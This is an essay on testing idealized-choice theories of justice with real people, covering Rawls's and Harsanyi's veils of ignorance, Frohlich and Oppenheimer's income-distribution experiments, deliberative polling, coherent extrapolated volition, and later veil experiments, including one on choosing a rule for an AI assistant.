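# Testing idealized choice on real people: veil-of-ignorance experiments and deliberative polling

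## Idealized choice and the idea of an experimental stand-in

A theory of idealized choice justifies a principle or policy by appeal to what people would choose under conditions better than their actual ones. Such theories have a long history in moral and political philosophy, and they differ mostly over which conditions count as better. Some require that the choosers not know which position in society they will occupy, so that they cannot favour themselves. Others require that the choosers know far more than people now do and have had time to think. The choice is hypothetical in both cases, and philosophers have mostly relied on reasoning alone to work out what people would choose.

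If a principle is right because people would choose it under better conditions, researchers might be able to test it by putting real people in conditions close to those. In *Choosing Justice*, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer (1992) reported an attempt with small groups of students, who had to agree on a rule for dividing money before any of them knew their own share. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced briefings, talk in small groups and question experts. Both procedures are proxies, meaning that their results serve as evidence of what an idealized choice would be. How good that evidence is depends first on which idealized choice one has in mind.

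### Four accounts of the better conditions

The best-known account comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined an original position in which the members of a society, or trustees acting for them, agree on the principles that will govern its basic institutions. They do so behind a veil of ignorance, which hides their own class, race, sex, talents, religion and values. The veil also hides the history and wealth of their particular society, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. The parties keep general knowledge of economics, psychology and the other sciences. Since they don't know what they will want out of life, they choose with an eye to what Rawls called primary social goods, which people need whatever their plans. These include money and property, basic freedoms, access to jobs and offices with the authority that goes with them,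 and the social conditions that let people respect themselves. Each party tries to secure a good share of these goods, without altruism or envy towards the others. The parties choose from a list of traditional conceptions of justice, and their agreement must be unanimous.

Rawls argued that people behind a veil of ignorance would settle on two principles. The first guarantees equal basic liberties. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and includes the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible.

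Rawls used maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, to argue against utilitarianism. He later denied that it could establish the difference principle by itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* points out, although many readers take the argument for that principle to rest on it. Maximin makes sense only where all the options but one carry a risk that the chooser could not live with. A society that protects basic liberties, guarantees everyone a decent minimum and then maximizes average utility carries no such risk. Against "mixed conceptions" of that sort, Rawls relied on reciprocity (the better-off should never gain at the expense of the worst-off), on the self-respect of people at the bottom, and on whether those people could go on supporting the arrangement in good faith.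 He conceded that mixed conceptions are much harder to argue against than plain utilitarianism. That concession bears on Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, where one of the options was a guaranteed floor with average income maximized above it.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds no one, because only actual agreements bind. Rawls did not intend this one to bind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a way to discover what people are committed to by the conditions they already accept as fair for such a choice. Rawls also called the resulting principles objective, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* connects this with constructivism, the view that a moral principle is correct because the right procedure of reasoning yields it. A realist, who thinks that moral facts exist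 independently of any procedure, could treat the parties' agreement only as a sign of those facts. For a constructivist, an experiment on real people therefore bears on what makes a principle correct, while for a realist it is evidence of what the parties would agree to, which is itself only evidence of the moral facts.

The economist John Harsanyi had reached a similar device earlier, in papers of 1953 and 1955, and drew a different conclusion from it. His chooser knows the society in detail, including what everyone in it wants, and lacks only the knowledge of which person they will be. If the society has $n$ members, the chooser assigns each possibility a probability of $1/n$. Harsanyi assumed that a rational chooser maximizes expected utility, which in this case is

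$$\frac{1}{n}(u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n),$$

where $u_i$ is the utility of being person $i$. That is just the average utility of the society, so the chooser picks the society with the highest average.

Maximizing average utility can conflict with concern for the worst-off. Suppose one society gives its three members utilities of 10, 20 and 60, and another gives them 15, 18 and 21. Harsanyi's chooser takes the first, with an average of 30 against 18. Someone concerned only with the lowest position takes the second, with a minimum of 15 against 10. Harsanyi (1975) argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that maximin leads to absurd decisions and that Rawls was wrong to build on it. In a note to the same article, he gave two readings of the equal odds. They can be an application of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities where there is no reason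 to favour any possibility, or a moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight from the start. On the moral reading, the odds express impartiality rather than a guess about probabilities.

Harsanyi's veil, which philosophers call thin, hides only the chooser's own position and leaves the odds known. Rawls's thick veil also hides the odds and other particular facts. Rawls made it thicker because parties who know what people in their society currently want will take those wants as given, including any that grew up under injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of racial prejudice bred by a segregated society. A procedure that gives equal consideration to every existing desire has to count the prejudiced ones too.

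Both veils are remedies for bias, but ordinary political choices also suffer from a lack of information. Frohlich and Oppenheimer mention in passing the "rational ignorance" of voters, the economists' term for not studying issues closely because a single vote has so little effect. The ideal of informed public opinion starts from this problem. On this view, the opinion that deserves weight is the one the public would hold if its members had good information, had heard the competing arguments and had talked them over with people unlike themselves. This ideal is less demanding than Rawls's, and it requires nobody to forget anything. A steelworker considering a tariff keeps the same interests and loyalties but now knows what the tariff would do to prices and jobs. Fishkin designed his polls to approach this ideal.

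*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) presents a far more ambitious version. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, proposed that a superintelligent machine should act on humanity's extrapolated volition, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and "had grown up farther together". He added that the machine should act on these extrapolated wishes only where different people's wishes agree.

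In Yudkowsky's simplest case, Fred lacks only one fact. He wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense he wants box B, since he would choose it if he knew. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer and asks him what the code of a safe superintelligence should look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, new skills and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and different possible futures of Fred might well give different answers. Yudkowsky calls the gap between the present person and the extrapolated one "distance". The present Fred would readily agree with his extrapolated wish at short distance once someone explained it, but would find it incomprehensible at long distance. When the proposal is applied to whole populations, a minority's strong and settled wish can outweigh a majority's weak and confused one, so the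 result can differ from a majority vote.

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on the reference site Arbital, sorts the improvements into more knowledge of facts, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some added self-control. Extrapolation and deliberation both add knowledge, unlike the original position, where the veil of ignorance removes it.

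The distinction between removing knowledge and adding it is not perfectly sharp. Rawls's parties know more social science than most real people do, so his conditions add knowledge as well as removing it. He also used a full-information ideal for a separate purpose, holding that a person's good is the plan of life they would choose with full knowledge of their circumstances, abilities and chances of success. The ideal observer of older moral philosophy, who judges from outside the dispute, was supposed to be both impartial and extremely well informed. Still, the distinction affects what any proxy can be evidence for. If a group agrees on an income rule without knowing its members' future incomes, we learn something about choice without self-interest but rather little about what the same people would want after ten years of study. A deliberative poll has the opposite limitation, since its participants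 know exactly who they are and what they stand to lose.

### From ideal conditions to a laboratory

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's case for experiments starts from the fact that Rawls and Harsanyi reasoned about much the same situation and reached different principles. They blame the method for this disagreement. A veil thick enough to remove all bias also removes most of the preferences and beliefs a person needs to make a choice, so the theorist has to put some preferences back in, along with some general beliefs about how societies work, on which social scientists disagree. The theorist also has to guess whether people would still accept the principle after the veil lifts and they recover their own tastes. The theorist's own outlook can influence each of these steps. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who complained that Rawls's parties reach Rawls's conclusions because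 they are "replicas of Rawls himself" with some altruism removed.

They add that real agreement involves give and take among people with different lives, and that one person thinking alone may be unable to foresee how such a discussion would end.

This diagnosis seems right about part of the disagreement but too hasty about the rest. Rawls and Harsanyi also differed over which rule of choice is rational when the odds are unknown, and counting how many students follow a rule does not show that the rule is rational. But both men also made claims about what people in that position would choose, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer insist that such claims are empirical. They ask whether people would ever enter into such a contract under the specified conditions, and what it would contain.

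Their argument for answering it in a laboratory has a simple form. Let $C$ be the ideal conditions of impartiality, and $C^*$ the conditions an experimenter can actually set up.

1. If everyone would accept a principle under $C$, it is a valid principle of justice.
2. Nobody can produce $C$, but $C^*$ approximates it.
3. So if everyone accepts a principle under $C^*$, that principle has a claim to be valid.

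A parallel argument supports rejecting principles. A principle that could not win substantial support under $C$ is presumably one to reject. Because $C^*$ approximates $C$, a principle that wins no substantial support under $C^*$ is presumably one to reject as well.

The conclusion is deliberately worded more weakly than the premise. Unanimity under $C$ makes a principle valid, while unanimity under $C^*$ gives it only "a claim". The step from premise to conclusion is inductive and needs the further assumption, implicit in the word "approximates", that what people do under $C^*$ is a fair guide to what they would do under $C$. Frohlich and Oppenheimer acknowledge that the two arguments together fall short of necessary and sufficient conditions, that an experiment might leave out some relevant aspect of justice, and that a principle with weak support might do better under another approximation.

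Neither argument settles the many intermediate cases, such as a principle that half the subjects favour. And if one group unanimously chose one principle and another group unanimously chose a rival, both principles would have a claim to acceptance, though no society could follow both. Frohlich and Oppenheimer therefore ask both whether any single group can agree and whether different groups under the same conditions always choose the same principle.

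Frohlich and Oppenheimer defend the inductive step by comparing it with physics. A physicist may state a law of motion for bodies in a vacuum. No one can make a perfect vacuum, so the physicist tests the law in imperfect ones, using supplementary theories about the effects of the remaining air. As the air thins out, the law's predictions should become more accurate. If they do not, the law is no longer of interest. Frohlich and Oppenheimer hold ethical theories to the same standard. As real conditions get closer to the ideal ones, people's choices should get closer to those the theory predicts.

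Taking the comparison with physics seriously requires a series of experiments in which the conditions vary, so that one can see whether the choices change, and in which direction. Frohlich and Oppenheimer did vary the stakes and the framing, and they ran groups in more than one country. But a physicist can measure how much air remains in the chamber and has a theory of drag to correct for it. They had no independent measure of how impartial five students had become, and there is no settled theory of how a little remaining partiality affects a group's decision. Stable results across many versions of the experiment would show that the choice does not depend on some detail of the set-up, but not that the series is approaching Rawls's original position, or Harsanyi's.

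Frohlich and Oppenheimer reject the complaint that they have not attained the ideal, because nobody could. They cite Plato, who asked in the *Republic* only for the closest practicable approach to his perfect state. They accept that a critic may properly question whether $C$ really is the set of conditions that makes for impartiality, and whether $C^*$ is close enough to $C$ for an initial test.

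Whether $C$ is the right ideal is a philosophical question that laboratory data cannot answer. Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about it, with Rawls wanting a thick veil and Harsanyi a thin one. Robert Nozick, who thought that justice depends on how people came by their holdings, would object to both, because people who don't know who earned what can hardly respect anyone's earnings. Someone who thinks people choose better with fuller knowledge would also reject either veil as a starting point. If any of these critics is right, even a flawless experiment would measure what people choose under the wrong conditions.

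Whether $C^*$ is close enough depends partly on evidence and partly on how the result is used. Differences between an experiment and the ideal matter only if they could change the choice. Frohlich and Oppenheimer concede that the stakes in their experiments fall far short of a person's life chances. Their subjects also know everything about themselves except the position they will draw, whereas Rawls's parties would not know even their own values. A devout student and an ambitious one can both be ignorant of which income they will receive, but each still has a settled view of what money is for.

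## How the choice changes when the veil is built differently

Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked groups of five students to consider four principles for distributing income. The difference principle, in their version, selects the distribution with the highest minimum income, while average maximization selects the one with the highest average. The other two also maximize the average, but subject to either a floor constraint, which guarantees a minimum income, or a range constraint, which limits the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. Most groups chose a floor constraint, and almost none chose the difference principle.

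Other researchers have since run many veil experiments, and two summaries of them seem to contradict each other. Teng, Wang and Yang conclude in *Justice, What Money Can Buy* that earlier experiments gave the difference principle little support. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues conclude in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (2023) that a veil tends to make people in the laboratory prioritize the worst-off more.

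Both summaries can be right because they are based on different measures. Teng and colleagues count the people who picked the option with the highest minimum. Weidinger and colleagues compare choices behind a veil with choices by people who know their position. If a veil moves someone from ignoring the worst-off to helping them a little, that is evidence that veils favour the worst-off, even though the person hasn't chosen the difference principle.

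The experiments also differ greatly in design. According to *Optimal inequality behind the veil of ignorance*, results depend on whether choosers know the odds, whether they see themselves as outside observers or as people who will live with the outcome, how much the veil hides, what backgrounds they come from, and how groups negotiate. The chooser's potential losses and the options the experimenter offers seem to matter at least as much.

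### Knowing the odds

Leong (2014), in *The Prince and the Pauper*, objected that paid veil experiments always test a thin veil, since subjects know their chance of getting each position. To vary the thickness, Leong gave an unpaid questionnaire to 195 people in seven groups. They imagined being one of two identical twins separated at birth. Twin A grew up in a rich neighbourhood, went to a good school and got a well-paid job. Twin B grew up in a poor neighbourhood, dropped out of school and struggled to afford basic needs. The twins then get the chance to swap places.

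When respondents did not know which twin they were, 60% called the swap fair. The share was 16% when they were certain of being the rich twin and 72% when they were certain of being the poor one. Views about fairness followed self-interest once people knew which twin they were.

Leong then had respondents imagine that A had a million dollars and B had nothing, told them their chance of being A, and asked them to choose how to divide the money.

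| A's share / B's share (dollars) | 20% chance of being A | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 / 500,000 | 65% | 34% | 24% |
| 800,000 / 200,000 | 24% | 22% | 55% |
| 200,000 / 800,000 | 8% | 40% | 15% |
| 1,000,000 / 0 | 3% | 4% | 6% |

In Leong's table, support for an equal split fell as respondents became more likely to be the rich twin. Leong concludes that people prefer an equal split when the veil is thicker, but the figures don't establish that. Leong counts a 20% chance of being rich as a thicker veil than an 80% chance, even though respondents knew the exact odds in both cases. When respondents had no odds, they judged only the swap and didn't divide any money, so Leong can't compare the same choice behind a thick veil and a thin one.

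Only the middle column gives the equal chances Harsanyi assumed. At even odds, a division that leaves A with 800,000 dollars and one that leaves B with 800,000 are the same gamble for the chooser. Yet 40% wanted more for the poor twin and 22% for the rich one. Either some respondents thought the poor twin deserved something for a bad start, or they did not think the question through, which they had little reason to do, since the questionnaire was unpaid. They weren't maximizing their expected money in the other columns either. With an 80% chance of being the poor twin, giving that twin 800,000 dollars has the highest expected value, but only 8% chose it.

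This questionnaire also cannot show whether people prefer the difference principle to average maximization. Every division adds up to a million dollars, so the average stays the same even when people raise the lowest share.

A study by Gerber, Nicklisch and Voigt (2019), which Teng and colleagues describe, varied the information more directly. The experimenters gave subjects full, partial or no information about their own social position, which depended on their productivity. Subjects demanded more redistribution when they had partial or no information than when they had full information.

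People behind a thin veil can also favour the worst-off. In *If You Can Be Reborn, What Is Your Desirable Income Distribution?*, Ogami, Taniguchi and Shibutani (2018) used conjoint analysis. They asked respondents to evaluate imaginary societies that differed in several features at once, then estimated how much each feature affected the evaluations. Respondents knew how each society distributed income, but not who they would be in it or how talented or rich they would be. They preferred a society with a higher lowest income to one with a higher average or a larger gap.

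Ogami and colleagues take this result as support for Rawls, contrary to earlier theory and experiments. The result does show that people care a lot about the bottom of the distribution. But someone who wants a decent minimum and a high average above it would also put great weight on the lowest income. In addition, the weight any feature receives in a conjoint study depends partly on how widely the researchers varied it.

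Inoue, Zenkyo and Sakamoto (2021), in *Making the Veil of Ignorance Work*, studied people's reasons as well as their choices. They ran online survey experiments using different conceptions of the veil and Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and particular judgments until the two fit. Ordinary people supported impartial reasoning that leads to the difference principle, but their reasons resembled neither Rawls's nor Harsanyi's. Inoue and colleagues point instead to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and to how lucky people think they are.

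That finding makes it harder to interpret a count of how many people choose each principle. If people choose the difference principle because they fear losses, they might choose a different one when an experimenter describes the same incomes as gains. Two people who choose the same principle may also abandon it under quite different conditions.

### What the chooser stands to lose

Rawls's parties choose principles that will govern their whole lives, whereas a student in a laboratory may lose the price of a lunch. Herne and Suojanen objected in 2004, as Teng and colleagues note, that nobody's income for the rest of their life depends on the principle they pick in an experiment. If Rawls is right that people protect the lowest position because losing primary social goods would be ruinous, an experiment without ruinous losses removes their reason to protect it.

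Teng and colleagues tried to reproduce such a loss in the laboratory. They began with a task from an experiment by the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch (2010). Each subject picks one of thirteen ways to divide experimental money between Player 1 and Player 2, without knowing which player they will be. The experimenters then pair the subjects, assign the roles at random, and carry out one member's choice.

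The first division on the list is the most unequal, with 240 units for Player 1 and nothing for Player 2. Each step down the list takes 20 units from Player 1 and gives Player 2 only 10, so half of every transfer is lost. The ninth division is equal, at 80 each, and has the highest minimum, but its average is 80, compared with 120 for the first. The last four divisions shrink the total further and leave Player 1 with less than Player 2, and hardly anyone chose them.

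After the division, subjects had two minutes to set as many on-screen sliders as they could exactly at the midpoint, earning 30 units for each. Some saw a number showing each slider's position, while others had to judge by eye. In practice rounds, the number helped subjects finish about seven more sliders on average, worth some 220 units, nearly as much as the largest payment in the first stage. In the experiment, this number display represented a primary good. In one version, everyone got it. In another, subjects got it only if their share of the first-stage money reached 75 units, and only the equal division gave both players at least that much.

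A subject who cares only about expected earnings can work out what to do. Let $w$ be the number of sliders the subject expects to finish with the display and $v$ the number without it. Under the threshold of 75, the most lopsided division has an expected value of

$$\frac{240+0}{2} + 30\cdot\frac{w+v}{2},$$

and the equal division yields $80 + 30w$ in either role. The equal division is worth more when $w - v > 8/3$, so anyone who gains three or more sliders from the display should choose it. The average gain in this version was 7.69.

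Seventy students at National Taiwan University took part in the version without a threshold, and 61 in the version with a threshold of 75. The share choosing the equal division was 14.3% without the threshold, close to the 13.7% in Schildberg-Hörisch's experiment, and 54.1% with it. In a separate lottery task, the people who chose equality ranged from extremely cautious to risk-loving. For 22 of the 33 who chose it under the threshold of 75, equality also maximized their own expected utility, given their attitude to risk.

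This is good evidence that support for the difference principle depends on the stakes, and it answers the long-standing objection that only an infinitely risk-averse person would choose it. But with a threshold of 75, self-interested subjects, defenders of the difference principle and defenders of a guaranteed floor could all have picked the equal division, so the 54% may include any of them.

Another version, with 70 subjects and a threshold of 35, better distinguishes a floor constraint from the difference principle. Every division from the fifth to the ninth now gives both players the display. Someone who wants the highest average that still gives everyone the display should pick the fifth, which gives 160 units to one player and 40 to the other. A defender of the difference principle should still pick the ninth. The share choosing the fifth rose from 11.4% without a threshold to 21.4%,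 a change that could be due to chance ($p = 0.11$). Expected utility helped predict people's choices in this version, but a special attraction to the equal division did not. That pattern fits a floor constraint better than it fits the difference principle.

Teng and colleagues later removed the threshold and let subjects divide the primary good itself. The good was now a margin of error, which let a slider count as finished if it was close enough to the midpoint. A lopsided division gave one player a generous margin and the other none, while the equal division gave both a small one. The two divisions were worth almost the same on average, about 12.1 and 11.6 finished sliders, so subjects had little self-interested reason to prefer either. Of the 40 subjects who divided margins, 35% chose equality, compared with 21% of the 38 who divided only money. The difference was only marginally significant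 ($p = 0.086$), even on a one-tailed test, which makes significance easier to reach.

Support rose to 66% when subjects divided the margins after having already made a decision about money. The order of the two laboratory tasks moved support by 31 percentage points, while the change from money to margins moved it by 14, although no theory of justice implies that the order should matter. Percentages like these are some guide to the direction of an effect but are poor estimates of how many people accept a principle.

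### What is on the menu

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's four principles all concern income. Rawls's second principle also requires fair equality of opportunity, which he ranked above the difference principle. The ranking is lexical, meaning that no gain to the worst-off, however large, could justify a loss of fair opportunity.

In *Decisions behind the veil* (2018), the philosopher Justin Bruner included this principle among the options and used a design that could detect whether people's behaviour followed a lexical ranking. He found wide support for both fair equality of opportunity and utilitarianism, with utilitarianism ranked lexically first.

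The finding supports Rawls's view only a little. People behind a veil do care about opportunity, which an experiment confined to incomes cannot detect. But if utilitarianism comes lexically first, opportunity only decides between arrangements that do equally well by the utilitarian standard. Such ties are rare, so opportunity gets far less protection than Rawls wanted.

People's choices depend on the number of principles offered as well as their content. Suppose someone wants everyone to have enough to live on and, beyond that, the highest possible average. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's menu lets this person choose to maximize the average subject to a floor constraint. If the only options are to help the worst-off or to maximize the total, the same person has to give up one of these aims, and may well side with the worst-off because having no guaranteed minimum is more frightening than a lower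 average. Researchers using the shorter menu would count that person as a supporter of the worst-off. Weidinger and colleagues, who offered just two principles, suggest that future studies add principles combining a guaranteed minimum with maximization, since these were popular in other studies.

### Insurance or concern for others

A person who picks the more equal option behind a veil may be insuring against bad luck, or may care how the other people fare. Schildberg-Hörisch designed her experiment to separate these motives. Some subjects divided money with a real partner behind a veil, while others faced the same kind of choice with no partner, so only their own risk was involved. If people choose more equality with a partner than without one, insurance cannot explain the difference.

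According to Weidinger and colleagues, she found that subjects gave greater priority to the worst-off when the decision affected other people. Teng and colleagues attribute the effect to the women in her sample. *Is the Veil of Ignorance Only a Concept About Risk in Loss Contexts?* adapted her design so that subjects faced losses. Subjects again made more equal choices when others were affected than when only their own risk was at stake, and this time the difference appeared in men too.

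Teng and colleagues repeated the comparison in Taiwan and did not replicate Schildberg-Hörisch's result. The choices of 38 subjects without a partner did not differ significantly from those of the 70 who had a partner and faced no threshold. With so few subjects, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, so it is weak evidence against the original result. Concern for others probably affects choices behind a veil, but how much is uncertain.

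When real subjects choose equality out of sympathy for a partner, the experiment has departed from Rawls's original position, and he might not welcome the result even if it pleases his followers. The parties in the original position are not altruistic, because Rawls relies on the veil to make them impartial.

Asking outside spectators is one way to try to isolate impartial concern, because they have no personal stake to insure, but their answers may differ from those of veiled choosers. In *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) surveyed questionnaires and paid experiments and concluded that people's preferences behind a veil differ from those they express from another position. They also found that many subjects reject the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, a standard axiom in welfare economics which holds that moving income from a richer person to a poorer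 one is an improvement if it does not reverse their ranks.

The difference principle requires even more concern for the worst off than this axiom does, so the axiom's unpopularity makes low support for the difference principle less surprising. Subjects also cared a great deal about the sources of income differences. A veil experiment that assigns positions by lottery gives them no information about those sources, an omission Nozick would have objected to.

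Teng and colleagues cite a veil experiment on individual choice by Traub and colleagues (2005) in which only 9% of subjects behaved as the difference principle requires. Support was also low in a study by Michelbach (2003) that used no veil, where 20% chose to maximize the minimum.

### Groups and voting rules

Rawls required unanimous agreement, and so did Frohlich and Oppenheimer. Other experimenters have let a majority decide or picked one member's choice at random. Random selection is convenient because it encourages each person to choose as if their choice were final, but it also means that nobody has to persuade anyone.

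Herne and Suojanen found that requiring people to agree can produce some of the effect usually credited to the veil. According to Teng and colleagues' description of the experiment, 60% of subjects followed the difference principle in a version with no veil and a very high cost of failing to reach unanimous agreement, while few followed it in the version with a veil. A plausible explanation is that someone who knows they will be poorest can refuse to agree, and the others would rather raise that person's income than bear the cost of failure. Behind a veil, nobody knows whether they will need that protection, so nobody has a particular reason to insist on it.

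If that explanation is right, hard bargaining among people who know who they are can produce the difference principle. An experimenter who ran only this version and saw 60% support might have thought it vindicated Rawls, even though it lacked the veil of ignorance he relied on to make the choice fair.

Discussion also brings in inequalities that a veil over future income does not remove. In *The Silent Sex* (2014), the political scientists Christopher Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg used a version of the Frohlich and Oppenheimer procedure with 470 participants in groups of five. They varied the number of women in each group and whether the group decided unanimously or by majority. Under majority rule, women in the minority spoke much less than the men. The gap disappeared when women were numerous under majority rule, and when they were few but the group had to be unanimous. Under majority rule,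 groups with more women also made more generous decisions for the poor.

The make-up of the group should not matter behind a perfect veil, because Rawls's parties do not know their own sex and all reason in the same way. But real participants know who they are and can see who else is in the group, so an agreement among five of them depends partly on who felt able to talk. An experimenter who reports only the principle chosen will miss this influence.

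### The greater good or the worst-off

Two large sets of experiments seem to disagree about how a veil changes people's choices. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants and found that the veil made people more utilitarian. Weidinger and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,508 participants and found that the veil made people more likely to help the worst-off.

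Huang and colleagues used particular dilemmas, asking participants first what they would want if they could be any of the people affected, and then how they would respond to an ordinary version of the same case. In *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions*, Suttie (2019) describes one experiment in which a hospital is short of oxygen and can save nine earthquake victims by taking one patient off it. People who had first imagined a one in ten chance of being the patient and a nine in ten chance of being a victim were more willing to take the patient off oxygen, and thought it more morally sound.

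In another experiment, participants chose between two charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one participant's decision with a real $200. The money would cure one person of blindness in the United States or two in India. Participants in the veil group imagined having a one in three chance of being the American and a two in three chance of being one of the Indians, as Karen Huang explained in Marketplace's *Want to be fair try ignorance* (2020). This group chose the Indian charity more often than participants who had not done this exercise.

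The veil exercise involves arithmetic and taking other people's perspectives, and either might have produced the effect without impartiality. The researchers tested this with a dilemma in which a self-driving car can save nine pedestrians only by killing its passenger. A comparison group did a similar exercise with the odds reversed, imagining a nine in ten chance of being the passenger. This involved just as much arithmetic but no longer gave each person equal weight. The group with the fair odds then gave more utilitarian answers.

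Weidinger and colleagues asked online participants to choose a rule for an AI assistant. They told each participant that they were in a group of four people harvesting trees for a bonus, although in most of the studies the other three were computer programs. The four fields ranged from sparse to dense. The assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the dense fields, or help the players who started out most disadvantaged. Some participants knew their field when they chose, while the others learned it only afterwards.

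A majority of participants behind the veil told the assistant to help the disadvantaged. In the original study of 239 people, the odds of choosing that rule were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as without it, though the confidence interval was wide, from 2.7 to 37.6. Two larger studies, with about 890 people each, gave more precise estimates of 2.6 and 2.2. In one of them, participants steered a figure around the screen to gather trees.

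The two sets of results are compatible because the oxygen and charity cases pose a different choice from the harvesting game. In the oxygen case, somebody dies whatever the doctor does, so the worst outcome is equally bad under both options and only the number of people who suffer it differs. A chooser behind the veil who wants the best average outcome will save the nine. So will one who thinks only about avoiding the worst, because saving the nine cuts their own chance of death from nine in ten to one in ten. Strictly, maximin ranks the two options equally, but the usual tie-break compares the next-worst positions, and so on upwards, and that also favours the nine. The charity case works the same way, with blindness in place of death.

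In the harvesting game, by contrast, helping the worst-off player means collecting fewer trees in total. A follower of Harsanyi who valued every tree equally would send the assistant to the dense fields, while a follower of the difference principle would send it to the sparse ones. A medical dilemma would raise the same conflict if the doctor had to choose between saving one patient's life and curing a great many others of a limp.

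The comparison groups differ too. In the harvesting game, people who knew their field had a selfish reason to pick the rule that favoured them. People who judged the oxygen case without the veil exercise had nothing to gain, but were presumably reluctant on moral grounds to sacrifice one person for others. Veil reasoning seems to weaken both self-interest and this reluctance, but whether weakening the reluctance is an improvement is morally disputed. Someone who thinks it wrong to take a patient off oxygen will say that the exercise led people to overlook a good reason not to do it.

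Weidinger and colleagues also examined why people chose as they did. In the original study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, on a standard rough measure. Their answers to a questionnaire on risk attitudes accounted for 6.5%. The researchers infer that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness. This inference is less certain than the main result because participants explained their choices after making them and seeing the harvest, and "fairness" is a natural word for anyone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged.

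Two smaller studies make the explanation harder to assess. In one, participants knew that the other players were computer programs, which presumably had no stake in the outcome, yet the veil still made participants more likely to help the disadvantaged. That looks more like self-protection than fairness, although mentions of fairness still predicted choices better than attitudes to risk did. In the other, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and left only bar charts of the results. People behind the veil still talked about fairness more than the comparison group did, but the veil's effect on choices was no longer statistically significant. With 196 people in the analysis, this does not rule out an effect, but it suggests that phrases such as "most disadvantaged" explain part of the effect seen when the rules are described.

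After the harvest, participants imagined another round in a new field, this time knowing which field it was, and chose a rule again. Their choices are informative when keeping the old rule would go against their own interest. In such cases, one of the larger studies found that 66% of the veil group who had chosen to help the disadvantaged kept that rule, against 30% of the comparison group. Among those who had chosen to maximize the harvest, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the comparison group kept their rule. The veil therefore made people more likely to keep only the rule of helping the disadvantaged. However, the extra round was hypothetical and paid nothing, so participants lost no money by keeping their rule.

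### What recurs and what depends on the design

The most robust finding is that people favour themselves less when they do not know their position. It appears in an unpaid questionnaire, in demands for redistribution and in an online game. Studies also repeatedly find that few people maximize the minimum when only money is at stake and equality is expensive, with three different teams reporting figures of 9%, 13.7% and 14.3%. Teng and colleagues list experiments in Poland and Korea that also gave the difference principle little support, so the result is not confined to American students.

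Support exceeds a third only when the experimenter changes something else, such as how bad it is to end up at the bottom, the number of options, or the penalty for failing to agree. Whether people choose equality for their own sake or for others' also varies between experiments.

| Variant | Most common or preferred choice | Support for the difference principle |
|---|---|---|
| Thin veil, imaginary societies (Ogami and colleagues) | Higher lowest income over higher average | Favourable, but a floor would fit too |
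| High cost of losing a primary good (Teng and colleagues) | Equal division | 54.1%, against 14.3% without the threshold |
| Dividing the primary good itself (Teng and colleagues) | Equal division | 35%, or 66% after a decision about money |
| Menu with fair equality of opportunity (Bruner) | Utilitarianism, ranked lexically first | Weak, since utilitarianism takes priority |
| No veil, costly failure to agree (Herne and Suojanen) | Difference principle | 60%, but few behind a veil |
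| Moral dilemmas (Huang and colleagues) | Shift towards the greater good | Untested in the oxygen and charity cases |
| Two rules for an AI assistant (Weidinger and colleagues) | Helping the most disadvantaged | A majority, with no floor on offer |

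## What the veil experiments show about Rawls's and Harsanyi's predictions

Of the 81 groups that settled on a principle in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, one chose the difference principle and ten chose to maximize average income without a constraint. About 78% chose to maximize average income with a guaranteed floor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer concluded that the results support neither Rawls nor Harsanyi. That conclusion assumes both men made predictions about people, and that the students were choosing among the principles they had defended.

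### Whether Rawls made a prediction

There is a good case that Rawls did not predict how real people would choose. *The Justice of Rawls' Original Position* (Ealy, 1981) collects passages from *A Theory of Justice* in which Rawls calls the original position "purely hypothetical" and denies that it explains human conduct, except by helping to account for our moral judgments and our sense of justice. Rawls aimed for "a kind of moral geometry". He stipulates what the parties know and want, and the principles should follow from that description as a theorem follows from axioms. On this view, students who choose a different principle show only that they are unlike the parties or have reasoned badly.

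Rawls also openly acknowledged that "we want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution." He thought that every conception of justice follows from some version of the initial situation. A theorist justifies one version over the others by showing that its conditions are reasonable and that its results match our considered judgments in reflective equilibrium. Ealy finds this circular, because the theorist picks premises to get the conclusion and then uses them to support it. A defender of Rawls would answer that the conditions and the judgments support each other, which is the point of reflective equilibrium. On either view, students' choices in experiments play no part in the argument.

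Frohlich and Oppenheimer reply that the deduction is incomplete. They rely on Hare, who argued that if the result of a hypothetical choice can't be deduced from its conditions, it stays open unless the philosopher fills the gap with their own intuitions. Rawls's parties want more primary goods, for example, but their description doesn't specify how much power they would give up for how much income. If the description leaves such trade-offs open, the parties' choice would depend on how people weigh these goods, which researchers can study.

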